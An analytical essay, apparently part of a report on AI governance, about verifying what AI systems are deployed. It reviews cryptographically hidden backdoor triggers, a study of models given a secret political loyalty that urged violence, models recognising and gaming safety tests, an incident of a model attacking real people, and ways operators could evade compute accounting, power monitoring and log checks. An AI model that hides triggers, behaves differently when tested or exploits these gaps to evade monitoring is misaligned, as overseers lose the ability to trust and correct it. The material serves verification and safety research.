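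For 95 per cent of flags to be right after one test, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000. None of the fingerprinting results above comes near that. The training-order test could, which is a good reason to reserve it for services that a less demanding test has flagged. The 90 to 95 per cent precision that Nikolić and colleagues report also depends on how many related pairs their benchmarks contained, and it would be much lower in a search where almost every suspect was unrelated to the registered model.

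### The model and the instance

All these methods need some output from the hidden copy, and outsiders may never see any if the copy is used only inside a laboratory or a ministry. For example, a company that secretly used a model to speed up its own research would not release the code and reports the model wrote.

When investigators can obtain a system's text, a match identifies the model but not the instance that wrote it. If they traced a propaganda campaign to Claude, the operator might be a customer of Anthropic or a cloud company who broke the terms of use, someone with a stolen copy, or a government using a version it received under contract. The fingerprint would be the same or nearly the same in each case, so it would not show whether the operator had permission to use the model.

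Watermarks could help narrow down the source of a text if every declared service added one, with a different key for each operator. Text that matched the model but carried none of these marks would then suggest an undeclared instance, although somebody might have removed the mark by rewriting the text. The investigator could also ask the declared operators to search their logs for the passage. Neither step would help much with a published model, because anyone may run a copy without a watermark or a log. A match to an unreleased model would be far more informative, since few people should be able to produce such text, though it could still have come from an internal instance that the overseer already knew about.

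## When the system shown to inspectors differs from the one in use

A developer may show inspectors one system and use another for its real work, so even careful questioning of the declared system may reveal little about the one in use. A developer might also use a single system that behaves well except in rare situations, which the inspector's questions are unlikely to include. An overseer who has found a hidden copy faces a similar problem, because someone may have altered the copy so that it only occasionally behaves differently from the original.

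Testing alone cannot expose a perfect stand-in, for the same reason that it cannot reveal a hidden copy. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which weights it is running, could show whether the tested file is the one in use, as the next section explains. It would not expose rare misbehaviour, because the same file produces both the good answers and the bad ones.

### How many random questions it takes

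Suppose a system misbehaves on a fraction e of inputs, and the inspector draws inputs at random. Each question misses the misbehaviour with probability 1 − e, so m independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − e)^m. If the inspector wants that probability to be at most h, then

(1 − e)^m ≤ h

m ≥ ln(1/h) / −ln(1 − e) ≈ ln(1/h) / e

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) is very close to e when e is small. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the misbehaviour, h is 0.05 and ln(1/h) is about 3, so the inspector needs about 3/e questions.

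| Share of inputs affected | Questions for a 95% chance | Questions for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |

Software could ask 300,000 short questions in a day, but testing agents takes longer. If each trial were a one-hour task, 300,000 trials would take 34 years on one instance, or 12 to 13 days on a thousand instances.

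The inspector also needs a way to recognise bad answers. If 1 answer in 100,000 is bad, the inspector should expect about three in 300,000. If the software that grades the answers wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, those three will be mixed in with about 300 false alarms.

After 300,000 good answers with no bad ones, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the system misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs like those tested. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still give up to 100 bad answers a day.

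The claim covers only inputs like the ones the inspector drew. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Let u be the share of inputs in real use that set off the misbehaviour, and L the extra harm it does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that answers identically except on those inputs. For at least one of the two, any estimate of the risk in real use will be wrong on average by at least

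(u · L / 4) · (1 − e)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test questions but in half of real requests, and always leads to the worst outcome. After 10,000 questions, the bound is 0.5 / 4 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points. The inspector would probably have seen nothing wrong, and the true risk could be either zero or 50 per cent.

### Triggers that careful questioning cannot find

Inspectors usually follow up odd answers and try the situations that worry them most, rather than asking questions at random. Srivastava shows that choosing questions this way needn't help. Suppose a developer chooses the trigger inputs by a rule that looks random, so that every input has the same chance e of being a trigger and earlier answers give no hint about which other inputs are triggers. The chance that at least one of m questions hits a trigger is then at most m × e, however the inspector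 picks them. With 10,000 questions and e at 1 in 100,000, that limit is 10 per cent.

The proof assumes that the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other input, but a real model might behave differently on some of them, in ways that inspectors could notice. A trigger spread evenly over all inputs would also be about as rare in use as in testing, so it would do little harm. The developer would want a trigger that is common in use but almost impossible to find in a test.

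In theory, an operator can use cryptography to hide a model's misbehavior from inspectors. Srivastava's construction uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input consists of a request x and a code c, and the model misbehaves only if f(c) = x. The operator holds the key, so it can work out the right code for every request in real use and attach it. An inspector who guesses a 128-bit code has about 1 chance in 3 × 10^38 of being right, and no inspector with a feasible amount of computing power could tell the model from a safe one.

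The result assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the inspector sees only inputs and outputs and cannot compute f. An inspector who could compute f could choose a code, calculate the matching request and trigger the misbehaviour. The model has to compute f internally, so an inspector with access to the weights might be able to recover f.

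In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir had already proved a related theorem using digital signatures. They showed that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it such that no efficient tester can find an input on which the original and altered versions differ, even by querying both.

Deciding exact equivalence was already hard in the worst case, but these proofs show that someone could build such a case on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces one, as Srivastava acknowledges. An operator who relied on such a trigger would also leave evidence outside the model, because some software would have to add the code to every real request, and any accurate log of those requests would contain it.

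### An audit for a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how well auditors can find a much simpler trigger in real language models. The researchers made versions of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

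The three versions had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations written to trigger it, and in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed techniques. They questioned each model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its private notes, had it continue raw text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of several levels of knowledge.

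| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate, any technique or model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the situation that sets off the behaviour | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus whom the model favours | 17% |
| 5 | The situation and the person | Not counted as an audit |

Auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the model favoured and could name that person in their questions. Even then, only 21 of 450 answers across the three models revealed the loyalty. Direct questions worked best, succeeding 10 to 17 per cent of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's answer or notes for it never worked. Auditors who knew the situation but not the politician also found nothing, probably because the situation is defined by which politician stands to gain.

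An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations and adapts to the replies, did no better at the first three levels. When it was told both the person and the situation, it triggered the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest unaltered model, which had no loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations at this level, so an auditor needs a comparison. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names. The model showed the behaviour 18 per cent of the time with the true politician's name and 4 to 8 per cent of the time with the four others.

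An auditor without inside knowledge could therefore try every plausible person in every plausible situation and look for a pair that stands out. With 100 people, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 100,000 conversations, and the search would still fail if the right pair were not on the list.

The zeros are less precise than they look, because a technique that works 9 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 17 chance of failing 30 times in a row. The models are also far smaller than frontier ones. On the other hand, the loyalty was rather crude, and Lamerton and Roger expect a well-resourced attacker could make one that appears more reliably.

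Screening the training data looked more promising. In one data set, five of the seven examples that a monitoring model rated most worrying were harmful. But screening requires the developer to hand over the data, and a developer with something to hide would choose which data to include.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently under test without anyone planning it, because it can recognise the signs of a test by itself, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so an inspector who read only its answers would have missed most cases.

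Evaluation awareness shapes the choices of newer models more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. This happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

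The lab Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model's awareness of being tested matters to an inspector only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results, which come from a few days' work on a single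 task, very tentative. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had described the same pattern a year earlier in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results a great deal, and giving it a false purpose made them much worse. The models seem to have responded to what they thought the tester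 wanted, and they often guessed wrong.

So a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use, even if the developer is honest and runs identical weights in both places. For the same reason, an inspector can't assume that a hidden copy, which inspectors never test, behaves like the declared one just because the files match. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will become harder to notice, since more capable models should be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

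### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have faced the same problem with cars. To approve a diesel car for sale, American regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected this test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its pollution controls fully when these matched the test, and in a weaker mode on the road.

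In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. A BMW stayed mostly within the limit on the road, so the instruments or the driving were unlikely to explain the difference.

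More laboratory tests would not have helped the regulators, because the software responded to laboratory conditions. In the sampling formula, e was close to 0 on the rollers and close to 1 on the road, so almost any trip would have revealed the excess. The researchers could find it by measuring the car on the road, even if they didn't suspect that the software existed.

The measurements alone did not prove deceit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the deceit in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The software used to deceive them was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

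An overseer could similarly test a public AI service by buying access through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers with those given during the inspection. The endpoint tests described earlier suit this purpose because the inspected system serves as the reference. A significant difference would need explaining, though the cause might be an honest change of settings.

The comparison with Volkswagen doesn't hold for a model that only a laboratory's own staff use. Outsiders can't query an internal system the way they can rent a Jetta, so the overseer would need the system's logs or someone inside the laboratory. The comparison also fails if the model rarely misbehaves even in use. Volkswagen's cars polluted on nearly every trip, whereas a model that served one official's interests might behave perfectly for everyone else.

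### The dispute over behavioural evidence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators expect behavioural tests to show more than they can. Such tests can show that a model has some ability, or that its bias or error rate stays within limits, but they say tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides the trait during testing produces the same test results as a model without it. They call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

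They surveyed 21 laws, codes and guidelines and conclude that none gives independent inspectors enough access to check every kind of claim involved. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but inspectors outside the company can check little beyond behaviour and documents.

The argument about evidence is sound, and the secret-loyalty audit gives it some experimental support. The argument about the law is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts in the original. They say SB 53 explicitly requires a report, and they infer that the report means little unless the developer can rule out things like hidden objectives. They also concede that many of these rules may be deliberately written to require a careful process instead of proof about the model.

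The best defence of behavioural tests is that they limit what a developer can get away with, even if they can't rule out everything. A system that misbehaves often will fail a large random test, so a developer who wants to cheat has to confine the misbehaviour to rare inputs or build a way to detect inspections. Confining it makes the system less useful for the developer's purpose, while a detector or a stand-in system needs engineers to build it, keep it working with each new model and keep it secret. Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts would make cheating harder still, because the developer could no longer tell which requests to treat differently.

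An overseer can also learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test it was taking. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. In repeat experiments, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that the setting is simulated.

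Seth and Sankarapu answer that limits on ordinary behaviour are enough in aviation because physics restricts how an aircraft can fail, but that there is no such assurance for AI. They want inspectors to examine models' internal workings too. In one experiment they cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But outside inspectors usually lack the access to a model's internals that such classifiers need, and Seth and Sankarapu admit that a developer could train a model to pass such checks. They would revise their position if behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release.

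Both sides accept that tests can bound common behaviour, so they disagree less than the paper's title suggests. A regulator could write the limits of testing into its rules. An inspector might certify with 95 per cent confidence that a particular file, with particular settings, misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests of a specified kind. The certificate would not cover hidden triggers or any system the inspector did not test.

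## Accounting for the work done in declared data centres

An overseer who can't find a hidden copy by questioning the declared one can examine the machines instead. If the overseer can account for every chip in a known data centre at every moment, no chips are left to run a hidden copy there. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, and so 24,000 chip-hours a day. If truthful records account for 23,500 of these, the other 500 could run about 20 chips all day, enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter model described earlier, which needs 16 chips.

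Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the overseer checks it. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the overseer's job into four tasks:

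- check that the operator has described its declared work accurately
- check that this work complies with the rules
- check that the declared clusters do no undeclared work
- check that no undeclared clusters exist

An operator who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the overseer does worst, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Small violations can also add up, for example if an operator combines a few unrecorded chips in a declared data centre with a few more elsewhere.

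Accounting for a declared site involves checking that its log is both accurate and complete. These checks need different evidence, because every entry in a log can be true even if the log omits a hidden copy.

### Re-running logged work

The overseer can test whether a log is accurate by picking entries at random, repeating the computation on trusted chips and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues trace this idea to a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues and to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking rules on large training runs.

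Repeating a chatbot's answer is awkward because the software picks each token partly at random. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, solve this by having the operator and the overseer use the same random numbers. A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula with a starting value, called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software then adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

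chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number and T is the temperature. An overseer with the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can calculate which token the declared model should have chosen at each step. The model can process the prompt and the logged answer in a single pass, which often handles three to five times as many tokens a second as generating the answer one token at a time.

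Small mismatches still occur because rounding varies between chips as well as between batches. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the overseer's chip gives "red" a total of 1.20 + 0.10 = 1.300 and "blue" a total of 1.00 + 0.295 = 1.295. The overseer expects "red". On the operator's chip, rounding raised the logit of "blue" to 1.01 and its total to 1.305, so the log contains "blue". The test measures how far the logged token fell short:

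δ = (total for the expected token) − (total for the logged token)

In this case δ is only 0.005, which rounding easily explains. A different model would more often choose tokens that fall short by 1 or more. More than 98 per cent of tokens normally match exactly, so their δ is zero. The overseer caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines known to be honest.

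Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives results for the hardest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty run scores worse than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Working memory stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
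|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An overseer who can tolerate only one false alarm in 100 needs more tokens. On a measure restricted to such thresholds, detection of the 8-bit working memory scores 0.718 at 1,000 tokens but still reaches 1.000 at 10,000. The temperature change is hard to detect because the honest runs came from several kinds of chip, and the differences between chips hid it. When the overseer's chips and software matched the operator's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. Re-running that many tokens takes very little compute, so an overseer could check every site often.

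The shared seed makes this test much more sensitive than the endpoint tests described earlier. The rank-based test could not detect 8-bit versions of two models. An operator can also adjust the temperature to pass a test that checks only the average likelihood of the answers, but this did not work against the seeded test.

A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal values instead of tokens. It doesn't need the seed, and it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. But it shows only that the declared model processed the text, so an operator could take text from any source, run it through the declared model and submit internal values that match.

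Both versions require the weights, and the seeded one also requires the operator's exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject. Checking may become easier if operators adopt software that gives identical results regardless of how requests are batched, because a single wrong token on matching hardware would then be suspicious. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that DeepSeek has published such software for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

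Even if every sampled answer matches, this proves only that those answers came from the declared model with the declared settings. An operator running a shadow copy would leave the copy's answers out of the log, and every entry the overseer sampled would still match. The other methods are needed mainly to find work missing from the log.

### Attestation by the chip

With attestation, the chip itself produces the record. Secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved system software. That software computes a hash of the weights and code that the operator loads, and the chip signs the hash with a private key that the operator can't read. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with the registered one. An unfamiliar hash would show that something unregistered had run, but not what it was.

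An operator could avoid this by producing certificates for permitted jobs but not for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues therefore propose making secure boot permanent, so that the approved software records every job and the operator can't delete a certificate or skip making one. This would address both accuracy and completeness. No other method gives as direct a view of what a chip is doing.

It also relies on the suspect's own hardware. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can use it to sign false statements, and such security features have a mixed record. Intel counted 55vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions, according to Baker and colleagues. The owner usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the overseer and the suspect are rival states, the overseer may also distrust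 the company that designed or made the chip.

Large models add a further difficulty because they run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development. It cites earlier work that found the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

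### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. When a model is spread over several chips, the chips exchange intermediate results for every token, so a tap between them would record a hidden job's traffic even if the job was missing from the log. Baker and colleagues suggest that devices vetted by both sides record a random sample of this traffic, and that trusted chips check whether the declared work accounts for it. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator has to share the key.

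The connections inside a server are the hardest to tap because they are proprietary or packaged with the chips, so a system that monitored every connection would need redesigned hardware. The cables between servers are easier to tap. But a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter fits in one eight-chip server, so only its prompts and answers would travel over those cables.

Cankaya and colleagues would instead tap every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Their proposed gateway hashes all the data that passes through it and sends the overseer only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the overseer picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If 1 record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

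The operator can't drop an exchange from its log without being detected, because the overseer already has the hash. Re-running the logged work doesn't show whether the log is complete. The gateway fills much of that gap, at least for a copy whose users are outside the building.

A hidden copy doing AI research inside a data centre could run for months and need to send out only a few pages of results. Cankaya and colleagues say their design prevents results from leaving but does not directly prevent the hidden computation. They also warn that an operator could encode information in ordinary answers, because checks that re-run the work tolerate small mismatches. They estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips writes 2,000 tokens per chip per second and the operator manipulates all of them. The leak would then be 40 megabits a second, enough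 to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

### Power meters and other sensors

An overseer can also attach its own sensors outside the chips, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. These sensors usually measure power, because every operation uses energy. The readings can help show what kind of work the chips are doing and how much.

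Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly because the current dips regularly, when the chip pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the weights. A shadow copy that only answers questions makes no such updates, so this method would classify it as ordinary inference, although it could find a secret training run.

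*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a stricter approach, in which the overseer records the declared work in advance and flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

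The method depends on a reference recording that contains only declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, detection of the hardest case fell to zero, and declared work triggered no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Overseers would have to witness the recording and later test the monitor with known forbidden work. Kimpson did not test hidden inference by the declared model, which would probably be very hard to detect because the chip would be doing the same calculations as in permitted work.

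Measuring the amount of work is difficult even with a perfect meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The operator influences the energy per operation through the clock speed, the number format and even the values being multiplied. It can do the declared work cheaply, spend the saved energy on hidden work, and present the total as an expensive but honest run. Leaving out the overhead, the share of the machine's capacity it could hide this way is at most

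β = h · (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might plausibly need, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation needs. Suppose declared work uses half the capacity, its operations cost between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and hidden ones cost 0.8. Then β is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25 per cent. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

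On Nvidia A100 chips, the full calculation gave a worst case of 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but one schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. With the strictest set of extra conditions, which included letting the overseer re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

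### Verified power-off

Demand for AI services rises and falls, so an honest data centre has idle chips at quiet times. An operator could claim that chips were idle when they were running a hidden copy. This claim is much easier to check if the operator switches idle servers off. A server that is off draws no power, whereas a hidden copy on 16 chips draws about 20 kilowatts. An overseer can detect that difference with even a crude meter, without access to weights or prompts.

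The overseer would still have to confirm that no second cable or battery supplied the rack, and seal or watch the servers so that nobody moved the chips elsewhere. Chips that are on but idle are harder to check because they draw some power, and the operator controls the fans and idle settings that affect how much. This makes hidden work somewhat harder to detect.

Powering chips off is suitable when they are surplus or when an agreement has taken them out of service. Baker and colleagues also list temporary pauses of whole clusters among the steps an overseer could demand after ambiguous findings. Keeping chips off leaves the operator without its reserve for busy periods, and it doesn't help with chips that have permitted work to do.

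### What a 2 per cent gap leaves

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips, and the overseer's methods together leave 2 per cent of its capacity uncertain. Then 2,000 chips could be doing undeclared work without the overseer noticing, enough for 125 copies on 16 chips each. At the rates worked out earlier, these copies would run 5,000 sessions at once and write about 10.8 billion tokens a day.

Two per cent is optimistic if power is the main evidence. The 5.9 per cent limit would leave 5,900 chips unaccounted for, enough for nearly 370 copies. This conversion is rough because the limit is based on arithmetic at full speed, while chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

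Longer observation helps if the uncertainty comes from random measurement errors. If the errors are independent from hour to hour, averaging over n hours divides them by √n:

| Hours averaged | Uncertainty | Chips unaccounted for | Room for 16-chip copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 1% | 1,000 | 62 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 500 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 200 | 12 |

Averaging works best against a copy that runs all the time. One that ran for a single hour would almost disappear in a 100-hour average. Averaging also doesn't reduce constant errors. If a meter always reads 0.5 per cent too low, 500 chips stay unaccounted for however long the overseer watches. Better calibration would reduce that error, but not the operator's freedom to vary the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter, so their 5.9 per cent comes entirely from that freedom and similar ones.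 To reduce that figure, the overseer would need tighter rules on how the operator runs its chips, or other kinds of evidence.

Surprise checks are one such kind. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. If 2,000 of 100,000 chips were running hidden jobs, snapshots of 150 chips chosen at random would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. Finding a single copy on 16 chips with the same confidence would take about 18,700 snapshots, or roughly six months at 100 a day, so the chance of detection rises the longer the copy runs. These figures hold only if the operator gets no warning and a snapshot is enough to recognise a hidden job.

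### When hidden work uses the same weights

That last assumption is reasonable when the hidden job is a training run or an unregistered model. A shadow copy with the registered weights is much harder to recognise. Its attested hash matches the register, its power signature resembles that of permitted inference, and its answers pass when the overseer re-runs them. It differs only in the requests it handles and the filters and logs those requests bypass.

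The hidden work may not need its own chips. Chips process sessions together in batches, so adding a forty-first session to a batch of 40 takes little extra time or energy. An accounting system that counted busy chips would miss the extra session, because every chip would be running the declared model.

To detect this, the overseer has to match requests to log entries. Attestation could help if it covered the serving software as well as the weights, and if that software could not process a request without logging it. The gateway could also help by keeping a permanent record of every prompt that enters the building. An operator might still disguise a forbidden request as an ordinary customer's, but the request would then be in the log, where the overseer could check whether it broke the rules. The operator would therefore lose the main advantage of a shadow copy.

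Some proposals don't help here because they were designed for training. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips, so that the groups can't train a model together. They deliberately leave enough capacity for text inference, so a hidden copy could run within the limit. They say it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and suggest securing the weights so that they never leave one closely watched data centre.

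### How ready the tools are

Re-running is the closest to everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues published software for it that works with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In November 2025 they used it to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each company for the model's most likely answer, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference. Answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from it, probably in large part because both companies used an older conversation format. The check needed no cooperation from the companies, but it worked only because Meta had published the model's weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the overseer some form of protected access.

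In a pilot related to attestation, the UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic and OpenMined, used protected computing to run confidential safety evaluations, according to Baker and colleagues. Testing a model is a much smaller job than accounting for a data centre. The two experiments with current probes each used a single H200, whereas a large site has many thousands of chips and a wide mix of permitted work. The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

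Relying on taps at the boundary also means assuming that no data leaves by another path, and an operator that owns the building has many. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers radio waves, sound, power lines and cooling water, among others. It proposes surrounding groups of servers with metal enclosures, masking stray signals with noise, monitoring for unexpected ones, and inspecting hardware without notice. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster. That estimate and the judgement that the defences would work come from a three-week study, not from a test.

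The defences are cheap partly because they don't try to stop every leak. The survey treats leaks of a few kilobits a second as acceptable, since copying out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years. But text is far smaller than weights, so a limit that protects the weights would still let a hidden copy send out a substantial share of its output. At the same 5 kilobits a second, it could send 54 megabytes a day, or about 13 million tokens at four bytes each, which is nearly a sixth of what it would write in that time.

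### Secrets, cost and power

Operators have good reasons to resist this kind of monitoring. A complete log contains customers' prompts and the developer's methods, and re-running the logged work requires the model's weights, which may be the company's most valuable property. Governments would object even more strongly. The Pentagon doesn't let Anthropic see what its staff ask Claude, so it would be unlikely to show those prompts to a foreign inspector.

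Most of the proposed safeguards let the overseer check data without reading it. Baker and colleagues suggest trusted clusters, where the overseer supplies and guards the chips while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. The overseer might learn only whether the operator passed or failed. In the gateway design, the operator gets its own copy of the signal sent to the overseer and can confirm that the signal contains only hashes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that stores hashes of a model's intermediate results. The system later re-runs small blocks of the computation inside a protected part of a chip, so the overseer never handles the whole model.

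The monitoring devices could themselves be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, open designs, scan the devices and take some apart at random. Monitoring would already be expensive, and these precautions would add to the cost. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap for every chip, and by one estimate Nvidia alone was due to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, but the larger margin of error would leave more room for hidden copies.

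Giving an overseer too much control is also dangerous. Some proposals would build chips that refuse to run without a current licence, so whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. Alternatively, the operator's own designated chips could issue the licences, with the overseer able to watch but not veto.

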